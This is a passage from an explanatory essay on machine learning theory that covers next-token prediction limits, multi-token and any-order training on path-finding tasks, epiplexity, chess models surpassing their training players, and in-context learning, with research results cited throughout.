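In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how closely real models match the table. The models came from the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and whose training text is public. About 99% of the contexts in a random sample would have occurred only once, so Izzo drew equal numbers from groups that differed in length and frequency. The match was almost perfect on 20% of the sample. Many of these contexts were stock phrases and bits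 of web-page code that occur thousands or millions of times and nearly always continue the same way.

The models departed furthest from the table on rare contexts. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the corpus, so the table gives the token that followed them a probability of 1. The largest model's prediction was much more sensible, about as uncertain as an even choice among 470 tokens. Not every departure was an improvement. One fragment of program code occurs 14,151 times with a wide variety of continuations, and the largest model's probabilities were still far from the true fractions. Izzo found that the models generally did poorly on frequent contexts with highly varied continuations.

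If the objective favours the table, something else must make models generalise, and Izzo tested a few possible causes. Chance differences between training runs aren't the cause, because two runs of the larger models tested agreed with each other better than with the table. The best-known bottleneck in the final layer of a Transformer isn't the cause either, because a solution with the same bottleneck could have matched the table much more closely on the sample. That leaves the rest of the learner's inductive bias, including how gradient descent searches and which solutions the architecture favours. These models are small and old by current standards, and Izzo looked only at contexts from the training text. The study therefore shows that the models don't become lookup tables, but it doesn't show how well they do on new text.

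### Facts that text does not determine

Now suppose a learner has unlimited computing power and an unlimited supply of letters written by two sisters. The letters often mention that Anna is three years older than Beth, but contain no other clue to their ages. The sisters could be 10 and 7, or 40 and 37. If both pairs would write exactly the same letters with the same frequencies, no learner can tell which pair wrote them, because every method gets the same input in both cases and gives the same answer. Statisticians say that the difference between the ages is *identifiable* from the letters, but the ages themselves are not. A single remark about Beth's first day at school would be nearly enough to determine both ages.

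This defines a data limit precisely and makes the octopus argument testable, because we can ask which facts leave traces in text. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out mathematically how much a learner could get from unit tests like those in Bender and Koller's Java example. Their setup strongly favors the learner, which can query whether any two expressions have the same value at any place in a program and always gets the correct answer. From a finite number of queries, it has to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from the representations exactly which expressions are equal in which contexts.

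If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and asks whether each one equals 2 + 6. At the first match, say 8, it stops and records the position in the list. The same search for 5 + 3 stops at the same position, so the second program can tell that the two expressions are equal. The learner can therefore recover all the equalities between expressions without a calculator or any objects to count.

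Once values depend on context, this can become impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number *M*. Programs in these languages check whether some number *n* is smaller than *M*. In one of the languages *M* is infinite, so the answer is always "True". Suppose a learner has tried numbers up to a million and got "True" each time. *M* may be infinite, but it may also be 1,000,001, in which case the next number gives "False". Trying more numbers doesn't settle the question, because *M* may still be finite and larger than all of them.

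The proof is sound, but it shows less about text than its authors suggest. Somebody who ran these programs instead of asking about them would see the same series of "True" results and be just as unsure after any finite number of runs, because finite evidence can't establish a claim about infinitely many numbers, even with contact with the world. The theorem also requires the learner to be right about every number. If it needs to be right only for numbers up to a million, about 20 questions are enough, because each one can halve the range in which *M* might lie. Merrill and colleagues also say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

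Natural text has no reliable source of answers, but it comes from people who mostly try to say true and useful things. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that this can be enough to determine when one sentence *entails* another, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is. Their simplest case is a speaker who picks at random among the sentences they believe. After saying "I have two cats", this speaker is exactly as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat "I have two cats", because both are true in every situation where the first remark was. "I have a dog" is less likely, because it is false in some of those situations. Every entailment could therefore be worked out from the probabilities of a perfect predictor of this speaker's text. A second theorem gives a more complicated equation for doing this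 when speakers try to be informative and brief.

Working out entailments by counting sentences is impractical. The 2022 paper estimates that about 10 billion sentences would be enough for four-word sentences, but that ten-word ones would take 10 million times as many. A network that generalises might need far fewer. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the equation on the probabilities of real language models. It detected entailment well above chance, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. According to the theory, people should avoid saying what they have already implied, but the models assigned such sentences higher probabilities than others.

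Real text fits the models' predictions better than it fits the theory. In books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sentences examined were entailed by the five before them, while the theory's speakers would produce roughly one such sentence in 100,000. People repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. The reversed test worked better in models that predicted text better, which suggests that prediction teaches something about entailment, even though the proof relied on wrong assumptions about how people write. Entailment is a relation between sentences, so these results don't show that a model knows, for example, what a cat looks like.

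By contrast, a newer theorem in Cheng and Cotterell's *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) sets a ceiling on how often any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. The ceiling is lower when the words leave more of the meaning open, and neither more training text nor a better network can raise it. In Mandarin, for example, a speaker can drop the pronoun and say the equivalent of "have chewing gum?", leaving the listener to work out who is meant. Cheng and Cotterell used about 900,000 subtitle lines from Chinese television, a fifth of which lacked the pronoun. Always choosing the stated pronoun, or "I" if there was none, was right 85% of the time, while the theoretical ceiling was about 94%. None of the six models they tested exceeded the ceiling or did much better than the simple rule.

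But the ceiling applies to interpreting a single line without its context. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context, and a language model that reads a whole scene gets that part of the context as text. A Mandarin speaker who received the same line alone on a slip of paper would also have to guess. The theorem doesn't limit what a learner can work out about the world from a library, where one text often supplies what another leaves out.

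### Can a model contain more than its source?

A different theorem often appears in arguments that AI can't surpass the people it learned from. The *data-processing inequality* says that computing can't add information about the world. Let *W* be the sisters' ages, *X* their letters and *Y* anything that somebody computes from the letters. Then *Y* tells us at most as much about *W* as *X* does:

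information in *Y* about *W* ≤ information in *X* about *W*

Because a language model is computed from text, people infer that it can't contain more knowledge than the text does, and so can't outperform the people who wrote the text.

The inequality does mean that no method, however clever, can recover the ages from the letters. It doesn't support the rest of the inference. It compares the model with the whole of its training text, which contains more than any one author knows. Its measure of information also leaves out the computation needed to derive one fact from another. The product of two primes determines the primes, so by this measure somebody who factors a 200-digit number adds no information. Axioms determine the theorems that follow from them, so mathematicians who prove those theorems add none either. Mathematicians still discover theorems that their axioms don't state, and a model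 may likewise be able to work out things that its training text doesn't state.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes computational work into account. Traditional information theory assumes an observer with unlimited time, while this measure assumes one with a fixed time budget. It splits what this observer finds in the data into structure it can learn and a remainder that looks random to it.

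Take some data and a time limit. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to possible data, and produce samples, within the limit. Each program has a cost in two parts:

total cost = length of the program in bits + average number of bits needed to record the data using its predictions

The second part is the program's loss, measured in bits. The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of the program with the lowest total, and the *time-bounded entropy* is that program's loss. A million fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because "each toss is 50:50" is a short program and a longer one wouldn't lower the total. An endless repetition of 01 also has almost no epiplexity, because a short program predicts it with no loss. Text has more, because better predictions can reduce the loss by more bits than they add to the program's length.

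The rare skill barely changes the average loss, but it saves many bits over the whole dataset. In a trillion tokens, 100 million would need the skill, and knowing the digit saves 3.32 bits each time, for a total of 332 million bits, or about 42 megabytes. The best program therefore includes the skill if the extra code is shorter than that and runs fast enough, though gradient descent may not find that program.

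Computing can create information for an observer with limited time. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random number into a long string that no efficient program can tell from real coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time would find only the short number in it, but Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly every bit of the string is new to an observer with limited time. Such a string has nothing in it to learn, so the proof shows that computing can create apparent randomness, but not that it can create useful structure. They rely on experiments to show that computing can create large amounts of structure.

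Nobody can search through all programs, so epiplexity is estimated by training neural networks. The simpler method measures the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss on four successive batches is 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits, the network has absorbed about 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls at once, so both give a small area. A stricter method trains a "student" network on text generated by a "teacher" network and adds up the divergence between their predictions at each step, which gives the length of an explicit code for the student. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times higher, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

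One set of experiments used rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Networks saw the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under one rule they learned this almost immediately. Under another they made no progress, as if the result were random. Under a third, Rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. The rules are equally short, so the length of the program that generates the data is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from it.

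### Why a simple source can require a complex model

The clearest illustration is Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules alone produce patterns that stay still, patterns that blink, and a five-cell pattern called a glider that travels diagonally across the grid.

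Suppose a learner has to predict the grid after a thousand steps. If it has enough time to apply the rules a thousand times, the rules are all it needs. A learner with less time has to use another method. It can learn to recognise common patterns such as gliders, learn how fast they move and what happens when they collide, and use this to estimate where they will end up. This takes a much longer program than the rules, and it uses concepts that appear nowhere in the program that produced the data.

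Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect. They tested the idea on Rule 54, which also produces moving and colliding patterns. One kind of network had to predict the final row directly, while another could work through the rows in between. With a small computing budget, the direct network did better. Its estimated epiplexity at first rose as the budget grew, which fits with it learning more patterns. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because that network had found the short rule.

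This is a good answer to the claim that a model can't be more complex than its source, but a weaker one to the claim that it can't understand more. The network with the most concepts was the one that lacked the resources for the exact solution, and a long list of patterns may be less of an achievement than the rule behind them. Still, people understand most things through such patterns; chemists, for example, don't work out every reaction from the equations of physics.

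Hidden information gives a more direct case of a model learning something its source didn't do. In another experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. It showed the network part of the table, hid the rest and then printed the sequence. To predict well, the network had to use the visible part of the table and estimate the hidden part from the sequence as it went along. The program, like the doctor who copies out a biopsy result, already had the information and didn't estimate anything. The networks learned to do both tasks, and their final loss matched what the two methods together can achieve.

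In a harder version, the program hid some bits of a row and showed the result of applying a scrambling rule to the whole row. The networks again reached the best possible loss, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. A predictor can thus acquire an ability that its source lacks, if it has enough computing power.

### The same data in a different order

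By the traditional measure of information, the information in one fact plus what a second fact adds is the same whichever is read first. For a learner with limited time, the order can matter a lot. For example, computing a product from its prime factors can be much faster than finding the factors from the product.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on records of online chess games. They trained one group of networks on the moves of each game followed by the final position of the pieces, and another on the final position followed by the moves. Predicting the position from the moves only requires keeping track of the pieces, while predicting the moves from the position requires working out how the game could have got there. With small computing budgets the two orders gave similar results. With larger ones, the networks that saw the position first had a higher loss but also a higher estimated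 epiplexity, which suggests that they learned more even though they predicted worse.

The researchers then trained both groups further on two new tasks. The groups did about equally well on chess puzzles, where the network has to find the best move. The networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which player is ahead and by how much. Both orders contain the same games, so the difference comes from the training task, meaning what the network had to predict and what it could see at that point. A lower loss therefore isn't always a sign of a more capable model, at least when the tasks differ.

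Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, not what the structure is about, so a high score doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful. The equal results on chess puzzles show that more structure needn't help on a particular task. Epiplexity also doesn't measure truth, since an elaborate fictional world could score as high as a textbook. Finzi and colleagues estimate that web text has more learnable structure than the same amount of chess records or small photographs. This might help to explain why training on text transfers so widely, but the comparison depends on the networks and budgets they used. They acknowledge that the simpler way of measuring epiplexity isn't rigorous. Developers also can't easily train a model to seek out structure directly because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, neither way of measuring epiplexity gives a low-compute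 signal that could guide each training step.

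## Experiments that change the objective and keep the data

Researchers have tested for an objective limit many times on Bachmann and Nagarajan's road maps, where networks learned to follow a road but not to choose one. The task is small enough to work through by hand, so we can see why the networks failed as well as how badly.

### One hard choice

Here is a map with two roads, where the numbers are towns:

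```
4 → 7 → 1 → 9
4 → 2 → 8 → 5
```

The network receives only the segments of this drawing, in shuffled order, followed by the start and the goal: 8–5, 4–7, 1–9, 4–2, 7–1, 2–8, from 4 to 9. The right answer is 4, 7, 1, 9. Only the first step is hard, because two segments leave town 4 and neither reaches town 9. Working backwards from 9 shows which one to take, since the segment ending at 9 starts at 1, the one ending at 1 starts at 7, and 7 is next to the start.

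*Teacher forcing*, the practice of supplying the correct answer so far during training, turns this one problem into three separate predictions:

| Route so far | Correct next town | Easiest way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Trace the road back from 9 |
| 4, 7 | 1 | Look up the segment that starts at 7 |
| 4, 7, 1 | 9 | Look up the segment that starts at 1 |

The look-up works for two of the three predictions, and for a larger share of them on longer roads, so networks learn it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. They tested whether the networks relied on it by giving them a random first turning. On all but the largest maps, the networks almost always followed that road to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

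Once the network has learned the look-up, its errors on the later towns are close to zero and no longer change it. Only the error on the first turning is still useful, and it gives very little guidance. To get 7, the network has to do every backward step correctly, and a method with one wrong step does no better than guessing. If a longer road needs four steps and the network could try 10 operations at each, only one of the 10,000 combinations lowers the loss. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem at this stage is at least as hard as *parity*, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Gradient descent is bad at learning parity because a rule that ignores even one digit is right only half the time.

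Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained a network on the first turning alone. It scored 50.2% with two roads and 18.9% with five, about chance level. So the first turning is hard to learn even without a shortcut. The shortcut does harm because it lets the network make the other predictions without learning to trace the route backwards, which they could otherwise have taught it.

On the road maps, the network fails at the first step because it never learned to predict which road to take first. This differs from small errors accumulating as a model writes. Given the right first turning, a small network completed routes of 40 towns with hardly any loss of accuracy. A program that checks and backtracks could help the network find the route on a five-road map by trying each road in turn, but the program would then be making the choice that the network never learned to make.

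### Predicting one token further

*Multi-token prediction* keeps the data and adds to the objective. At each position, the network has to predict the next token and, through extra outputs, one or more of the tokens after it. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this with next-token training on maps with two roads of five towns each. The next-token networks stayed at 50% however much data they received. Networks trained to predict just one further token reached 100% with 500,000 training maps. Both kinds answered one town at a time using the ordinary next-token output, so the extra outputs mattered only during training.

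On the small map above, the extra output has to predict 1 when the route so far contains only 4. Tracing back one step from the goal gives 1, and tracing back one more gives 7, so the extra prediction is an intermediate step toward the hard one. The look-up shortcut is still available, because training still supplies the correct route so far.

Huang and colleagues prove how this works for a very small case, two roads of three towns. One of their examples lists the segments 3–7, 6–0, 7–2 and 3–6, then the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The network receives these as a row of ten numbers:

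```
3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3
```

It has to predict 6, the town between 3 and 0. A Transformer works in layers, and in each layer every position can copy information from earlier positions through a mechanism called *attention*. Two layers are enough for this task. In the first, each position copies the number on its left, so the last position gets the goal, 0, and the 0 in the segment 6–0 gets 6. In the second, the last position matches its copied 0 with the 0 in that segment and copies the 6 stored there.

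The network can represent this solution whichever objective it trains on, but it learns the solution only when the objective includes the extra output. That output has to predict the goal, which is always one place to the left of the last number, so its error pushes the first layer to attend one place to the left. The next-token output has to predict 6, which is never in that place. Early in training, before the second layer has learned anything, the next-token error therefore pushes the first layer to attend everywhere else. The extra prediction is trivial because the goal is already in the prompt, but it trains a component that next-token prediction needs and can't train alone.

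The proof uses a much simplified setup in which the extra output reads directly from the first layer and the two layers train one after the other. But an ordinary eight-layer network behaved similarly on maps with five roads. With next-token training, it got 97% of its training maps right but only 20% of new ones, and it attended mainly to the start. A network that predicted three tokens at a time got every map right and attended mainly to the goal.

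Multi-token prediction doesn't reliably fix the problem, though. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested several objectives on five-road maps with other small networks. The networks with four prediction outputs failed, and only a network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached a perfect score.

### Maps without the shortcut

Huang and colleagues tested whether multi-token prediction helps only by getting around the look-up. They used maps in which the road forks at every stop, so the route so far no longer determines the next town but always leaves two candidates. Next-token networks now learned to find the way, and improved with more data and parameters. Multi-token networks still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce.

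This result counts against the argument that next-token prediction can't teach a network to look ahead, because here it did once the data stopped offering an easier way to predict most of the answer. However, Huang and colleagues point out that the number of possible small trees is finite, so a large enough network with enough examples might memorise them.

They also tried two kinds of puzzle. In 3-SAT, the network has to set seven variables to true or false so that 45 conditions all hold. Networks trained to predict the next token solved 10.40% of new puzzles, while those trained to predict seven tokens at a time solved 87.47%. In Countdown, the network has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example (97 − 40) / (14 − 11) = 19. The same change in training raised the Countdown score only from 60.27% to 64.93%. Both puzzles seem to require working out the whole solution before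 writing the first token, so that requirement alone doesn't explain when the extra predictions help. The 3-SAT networks had only 50,000 training examples, while the Countdown networks had a million, so some of the 3-SAT gap might close with more data.

### Predicting in other orders

Asking for the route in reverse, the fix that worked even for small networks, turns every step into a look-up. The target for the small map becomes 9, 1, 7, 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan's smallest network still couldn't learn maps with 20 roads, however. Reversing the order also helps with addition. Networks learned to add three-digit numbers from fewer examples when they wrote the last digit of the answer first, as pupils do when they carry from right to left. But this method requires knowing beforehand which order is easier, and nobody knows that for most text.

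Some of the networks that trained with the route so far hidden learned the backward order without being given it. GPT-2 Large, which had already trained on web text, learned the towns nearest the goal first and the first turning last. It scored about 98% or more on four of the six kinds of map.

A more general approach is to train the network to predict tokens in every order at once. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (*The Factorization Curse*, 2024) developed it to address the *reversal curse*. A model trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" can learn to answer "Paris is the capital of which country?" and still fail on "What is the capital of France?" The sentence determines both answers, so the failure isn't due to missing data. By the chain rule, the probabilities for one order determine those for every other order, but left-to-right training never requires the network to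 compute the others. Kitouni and colleagues hid a random share of the tokens in each text, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and trained the network to fill them in from the rest.

Kitouni and colleagues first compared next-token and any-order training on made-up pairs of keys and values. Next-token training reached 100% accuracy at supplying the value for a key but 0% at supplying the key for a value. Any-order training reached 100% at both. On 10,000 invented biographies, next-token training never recovered a name from a birth date, while any-order training did so 68% of the time. On the road maps, any-order training scored 100% and next-token training 50%. The main comparisons used a different architecture for the any-order objective, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when every objective used the same one, so the architecture probably doesn't explain the gap.

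Results on real text were less favourable. On questions about Wikipedia articles, any-order training raised backward accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered forward accuracy from 14% to 11%. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is much harder than predicting the next word, and the network learned the backward direction slowly.

Training on each sequence both forwards and fully reversed didn't help with the maps, where the network scored 49%. Bachmann and Nagarajan succeeded with reversed routes, but they reversed only the answer and left the map in front of it. In a fully reversed sequence, the route comes before the map, so the network has to predict the route without the map as input.

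In the Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues, one part of the network reads the beginning of a text and another reads the ending backwards. Together they predict the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. When it answers a question, the network receives an empty ending and writes from left to right as usual. It solved all three kinds of map that Hu and colleagues tried, including those with roads of 20 towns, but fell to chance when they removed either the backward reader or the prediction of the earlier token. Because the backward reader changes the learner, this doesn't test the objective alone. The perfect scores also depended on an endless supply of new maps. The method did worse with a fixed set of 200,000, according to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025).

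### The same objective on rearranged data

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed this limit without changing the objective, even though the earlier results seemed to show that the objective caused it. In half of their training examples, they copied a later piece of the route and inserted it before the first turning, between two special markers. For the small map, an altered answer would read 4, [1], 7, 1, 9. They then trained a one-billion-parameter language model by ordinary next-token prediction.

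On maps with 2, 5 and 20 roads of five towns each, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, even when the model wrote only the plain route at test time. On maps with two roads of ten towns each, accuracy stayed near chance when the model wrote only the plain route, but reached 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate piece.

The altered examples change which token comes next without adding any facts about the maps. After 4 and the opening marker, the next token is now 1, which is also what Huang's extra output has to predict on this map. The same help can therefore count as a change of objective or a change of data, depending on whether a programmer puts it in the scoring or in the text. Huang's experiments still show that changing the objective is enough to raise the limit on how sophisticated the solutions can become. But they don't show that next-token prediction alone caused the limit,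 because it failed in combination with a particular way of writing out the problem.

Hu and colleagues tried two rearrangements that did not help. One replaced the goal with a town partway along the road, and the other moved a middle stretch of the text to the end. Their networks started from random parameters, while Thankaraj and colleagues started from a model already trained on text, so it is unclear whether the learner or the rearrangement made the difference.

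Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as a sign that next-token prediction has trouble with planning tasks in general. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls that conclusion "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Small changes made the task learnable for tiny networks trained on next-token prediction. One change listed each road's segments in order, though still mixed in with the segments of other roads. Another hid or replaced some of the towns in the correct route during training.

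Hiding towns helps because it creates easier versions of the problem. If the 7 is missing from "4, 7", the network can't look up the segment that starts at 7. It has to find the 1 by stepping back once from the goal, which is part of what the first turning requires. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard partly because it contains one hard decision and no simpler cases of the same kind to learn from. Ordinary text probably contains plenty of simpler cases, although nobody has shown that it has them for every skill. Frydenlund's repairs worked less and less well as the roads became longer or more numerous.

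A larger model can also raise the limit, up to a point. Thankaraj and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter model learned to solve the five-town maps with two and five roads through plain next-token training, while their one-billion-parameter model had scored no better than chance on them. They speculate that larger networks are better at computing things before they become useful. The larger model still scored at chance with 20 roads or with ten-town roads.

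### From road maps to language models

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same thing happens with stories. Suppose a man betrays his friend and is later revealed as a double agent acting under orders. The author planned the explanation before writing the betrayal. A network in training receives the betrayal first, so it can fit the explanation to what has already happened, much as it looks up the next town. Bachmann and Nagarajan predicted that such a network would add arbitrary twists and then force a resolution. They presented this as a conjecture and acknowledged that they hadn't tested very large models or ordinary text.

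The little evidence there is doesn't favour the conjecture. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models on short children's stories, with and without sentences inserted from later in the story, and had GPT-4 compare the results. When both models wrote freely, GPT-4 chose the model trained with insertions over the plain next-token model only 40% of the time. But when a user specified where the story should go, GPT-4 chose the model trained with insertions 77% of the time over a next-token model that received the goal through examples in its prompt. The stories are simple, and GPT-4's choices are a rough measure of planning.

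Unlike the map networks, language models can also get around the hard first token by writing out their working before they answer. A model that first writes "9 comes from 1, and 1 comes from 7" replaces the hard choice with a series of look-ups. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that training on such steps would avoid the failure, but they doubt that anyone could supply the steps for something as open-ended as a story.

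Multi-token prediction has become common in large models. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Its popularity is only weak evidence that next-token prediction was limiting these models, because the extra outputs also speed up generation. They draft several tokens with little compute, and the main model then checks the draft in a single pass.

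Direct comparisons of next-token and multi-token training have had mixed results. *AdaMTP* (2026) compared them on three existing language models and eight tests, and standard multi-token training did worse on average than next-token training on all three models. A version that skips the extra predictions where the upcoming text is too unpredictable did better than next-token training, most clearly in mathematical reasoning. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) proposes another modification, which raised the average score on four of the five models tested.

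Teoh's analysis suggests why the extra predictions help less here than on the maps. The training signal from an extra output has two parts. The first pulls that output towards the model's own prediction a few tokens later, when it has read more of the text. The second comes from the gap between that later prediction and the word that actually occurs, and much of this gap is chance. In networks from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the second part interfered with learning, and more so in the larger ones. Removing it improved next-token prediction at every size. On a road map, the prompt determines every later town, so the network could always work out the right answer to an extra prediction. In ordinary text, a word several places ahead is often unpredictable, so training a network to predict it adds mostly noise.

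## Experiments that change the data and keep the objective

Chess players have ratings, so a researcher can cap the quality of the games a network learns from, then check whether the network stays below the cap. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, did this with games from the website Lichess. They trained three networks, one for each maximum player rating of 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each had 50 million parameters and learned only to predict the next character of a game record, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The researchers did not give the networks a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

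Zhang and colleagues rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. The networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network with a cap of 1500 didn't exceed that rating.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Suppose a position offers five moves, and players choose the best one 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. A perfect imitator gives the moves these same probabilities. A program that picks moves at random in those proportions plays the best move 60% of the time, but it would play the best move every time if it always picked the most likely one.

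Most systems have a setting called the *temperature* that adjusts between these two. At a temperature of 1, the program picks moves in proportion to their probabilities. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities first, so 0.6 becomes 0.36 and each 0.1 becomes 0.01, and the best move gets 0.36 out of 0.40, or 90%. Close to zero, it nearly always picks the most likely move. The program reached the rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001.

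Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat its best source. If three players contribute equally to the data and find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the imitator finds it 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote.

The vote can work even if every player knows only half the game. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings but guesses among five moves in endgames, and another does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player is right 60% of the time. In any position, one of them knows the best move and the other guesses, so that move gets 60% of the probability and the others get 10% each. An imitator that always plays the most likely move is therefore right in every position.

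Now suppose that 60% of players fall for the same trap and 40% avoid it. The most likely move is then the mistake, so a program that always plays the most likely move will always get this position wrong, while one that samples at a temperature of 1 will get it right 40% of the time.

This could explain why the third network didn't improve on its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a similarly error-prone player rated 2000. They measured how much players' choices varied in common positions and found less variety in the games with the higher cap. But that measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The limit could also be in the learner. The networks were all the same size, and a network with 50 million parameters and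 no view of the board may not be able to play much better than 1500, whatever games it learns from.

The unique positions also complicate the voting explanation. After about 15 moves, each position usually has only one recorded move, so there aren't several moves to average. The network can average out errors there only by treating similar positions alike, which depends on its inductive bias.

The improvement came mostly from a few important moments. For the network with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per move, but by more than five in some positions. That fits with players who play reasonably well until they blunder.

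So an imitator can outperform any single person who helped produce its data. But Zhang and colleagues note that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. The vote only selects moves that somebody might have played.

### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can exceed the sources it learns from. They invented a world of people, places and organisations, and simulated experts who wrote about it, each with some true and some false beliefs. Because the facts were invented, a model couldn't have learned them anywhere else.

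The simplest experiment reproduced the averaging effect. Each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, yet a GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 are split among many different wrong ones, so the correct answer is the most common.

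This kind of vote fails when people share the same mistakes, as real people often do. But people also tend to write more about what they know, which can still help. Suppose nine people believe the same myth about contract law and mention it once each, while one lawyer knows better and explains the point 20 times. The correct version then outnumbers the myth 20 to 9, even though nine of the ten writers are wrong. In simulations where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, Abreu and colleagues found that a model could become almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

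Neither route gets a model to an answer that none of its sources knew. For that, Abreu and colleagues used questions that require combining two facts. Say one expert knows that Mira works for Tolven, and another knows that Tolven is based in the town of Aske. Neither expert knows which town Mira's employer is based in, although the answer follows from what the two of them wrote.

A language model with a billion parameters learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these joined questions correctly. Shortcuts, such as always naming the most common town, would score 20%. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote down the middle step ("Tolven") before it answered, the score rose above 60%. That step adds no facts about Mira or Tolven, so most of the original failure came from the model's inability to reliably join two facts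 it had learned without writing the middle step, rather than from a data limit.

The score also rose steadily as the training text included more joined questions that a single expert could answer. Training on facts combined within one subject helped the model combine facts across subjects.

### When variety beats memorising

The network in the spring example learned one number for one spring. In a harder version, the network gets a different spring each time. It receives a few measurements, such as "1 newton, 3 centimetres; 2 newtons, 6 centimetres", and has to predict the stretch at 4 newtons. Its parameters stay fixed while it does this, so it has to infer the spring's number from those measurements. This is called *in-context learning*.

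If the training data contains only a limited set of springs, there are two good ways to do the task. Suppose the set contains springs that stretch 1, 2 and 5 centimetres per newton, and the new one stretches 3. A memorising method asks which known spring fits the measurements best. The answer is 2, so it predicts 8 centimetres. A general method estimates the number afresh. With the formula and the noise setting from the experiment described next, it gets 2.86 and predicts 11.4 centimetres, close to the true 12. (The estimate is a little low because the formula allows for errors in the measurements.)

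On the training springs, the memorising method does better on average than the general method, because it uses the exact set of springs that can occur. A network that only minimised its training loss would therefore memorise, however many springs there were.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of distinct regression rules in a network's training data while keeping the total number of training sequences the same. Each rule had eight hidden numbers, and the network saw up to 16 examples of it.

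When trained on up to about 64 rules, the network behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new rules. With more rules, it began to beat the memorising method on new ones. But training on more examples of the same rules still pushed it towards memorising and made it worse on new rules, until the number of rules passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples of the same rules improved its performance on new ones until it did about as well as the best possible general method.

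Above the threshold, the network's training loss was higher than memorising would have given, so its ability to handle new rules came with a worse score on the training objective. This result is hard to reconcile with the premise that training gives a model only the abilities it needs to score well, and it fits Izzo's finding that language models don't turn into lookup tables.

The threshold depends on the network and its training as well as the data. It was lower for a smaller network, which crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and a penalty on large parameters also lowered it. Having less capacity to memorise may help a network generalise from fewer rules. With more hidden numbers in each rule, the threshold rose only roughly in proportion, even though the space of possible rules grows exponentially.

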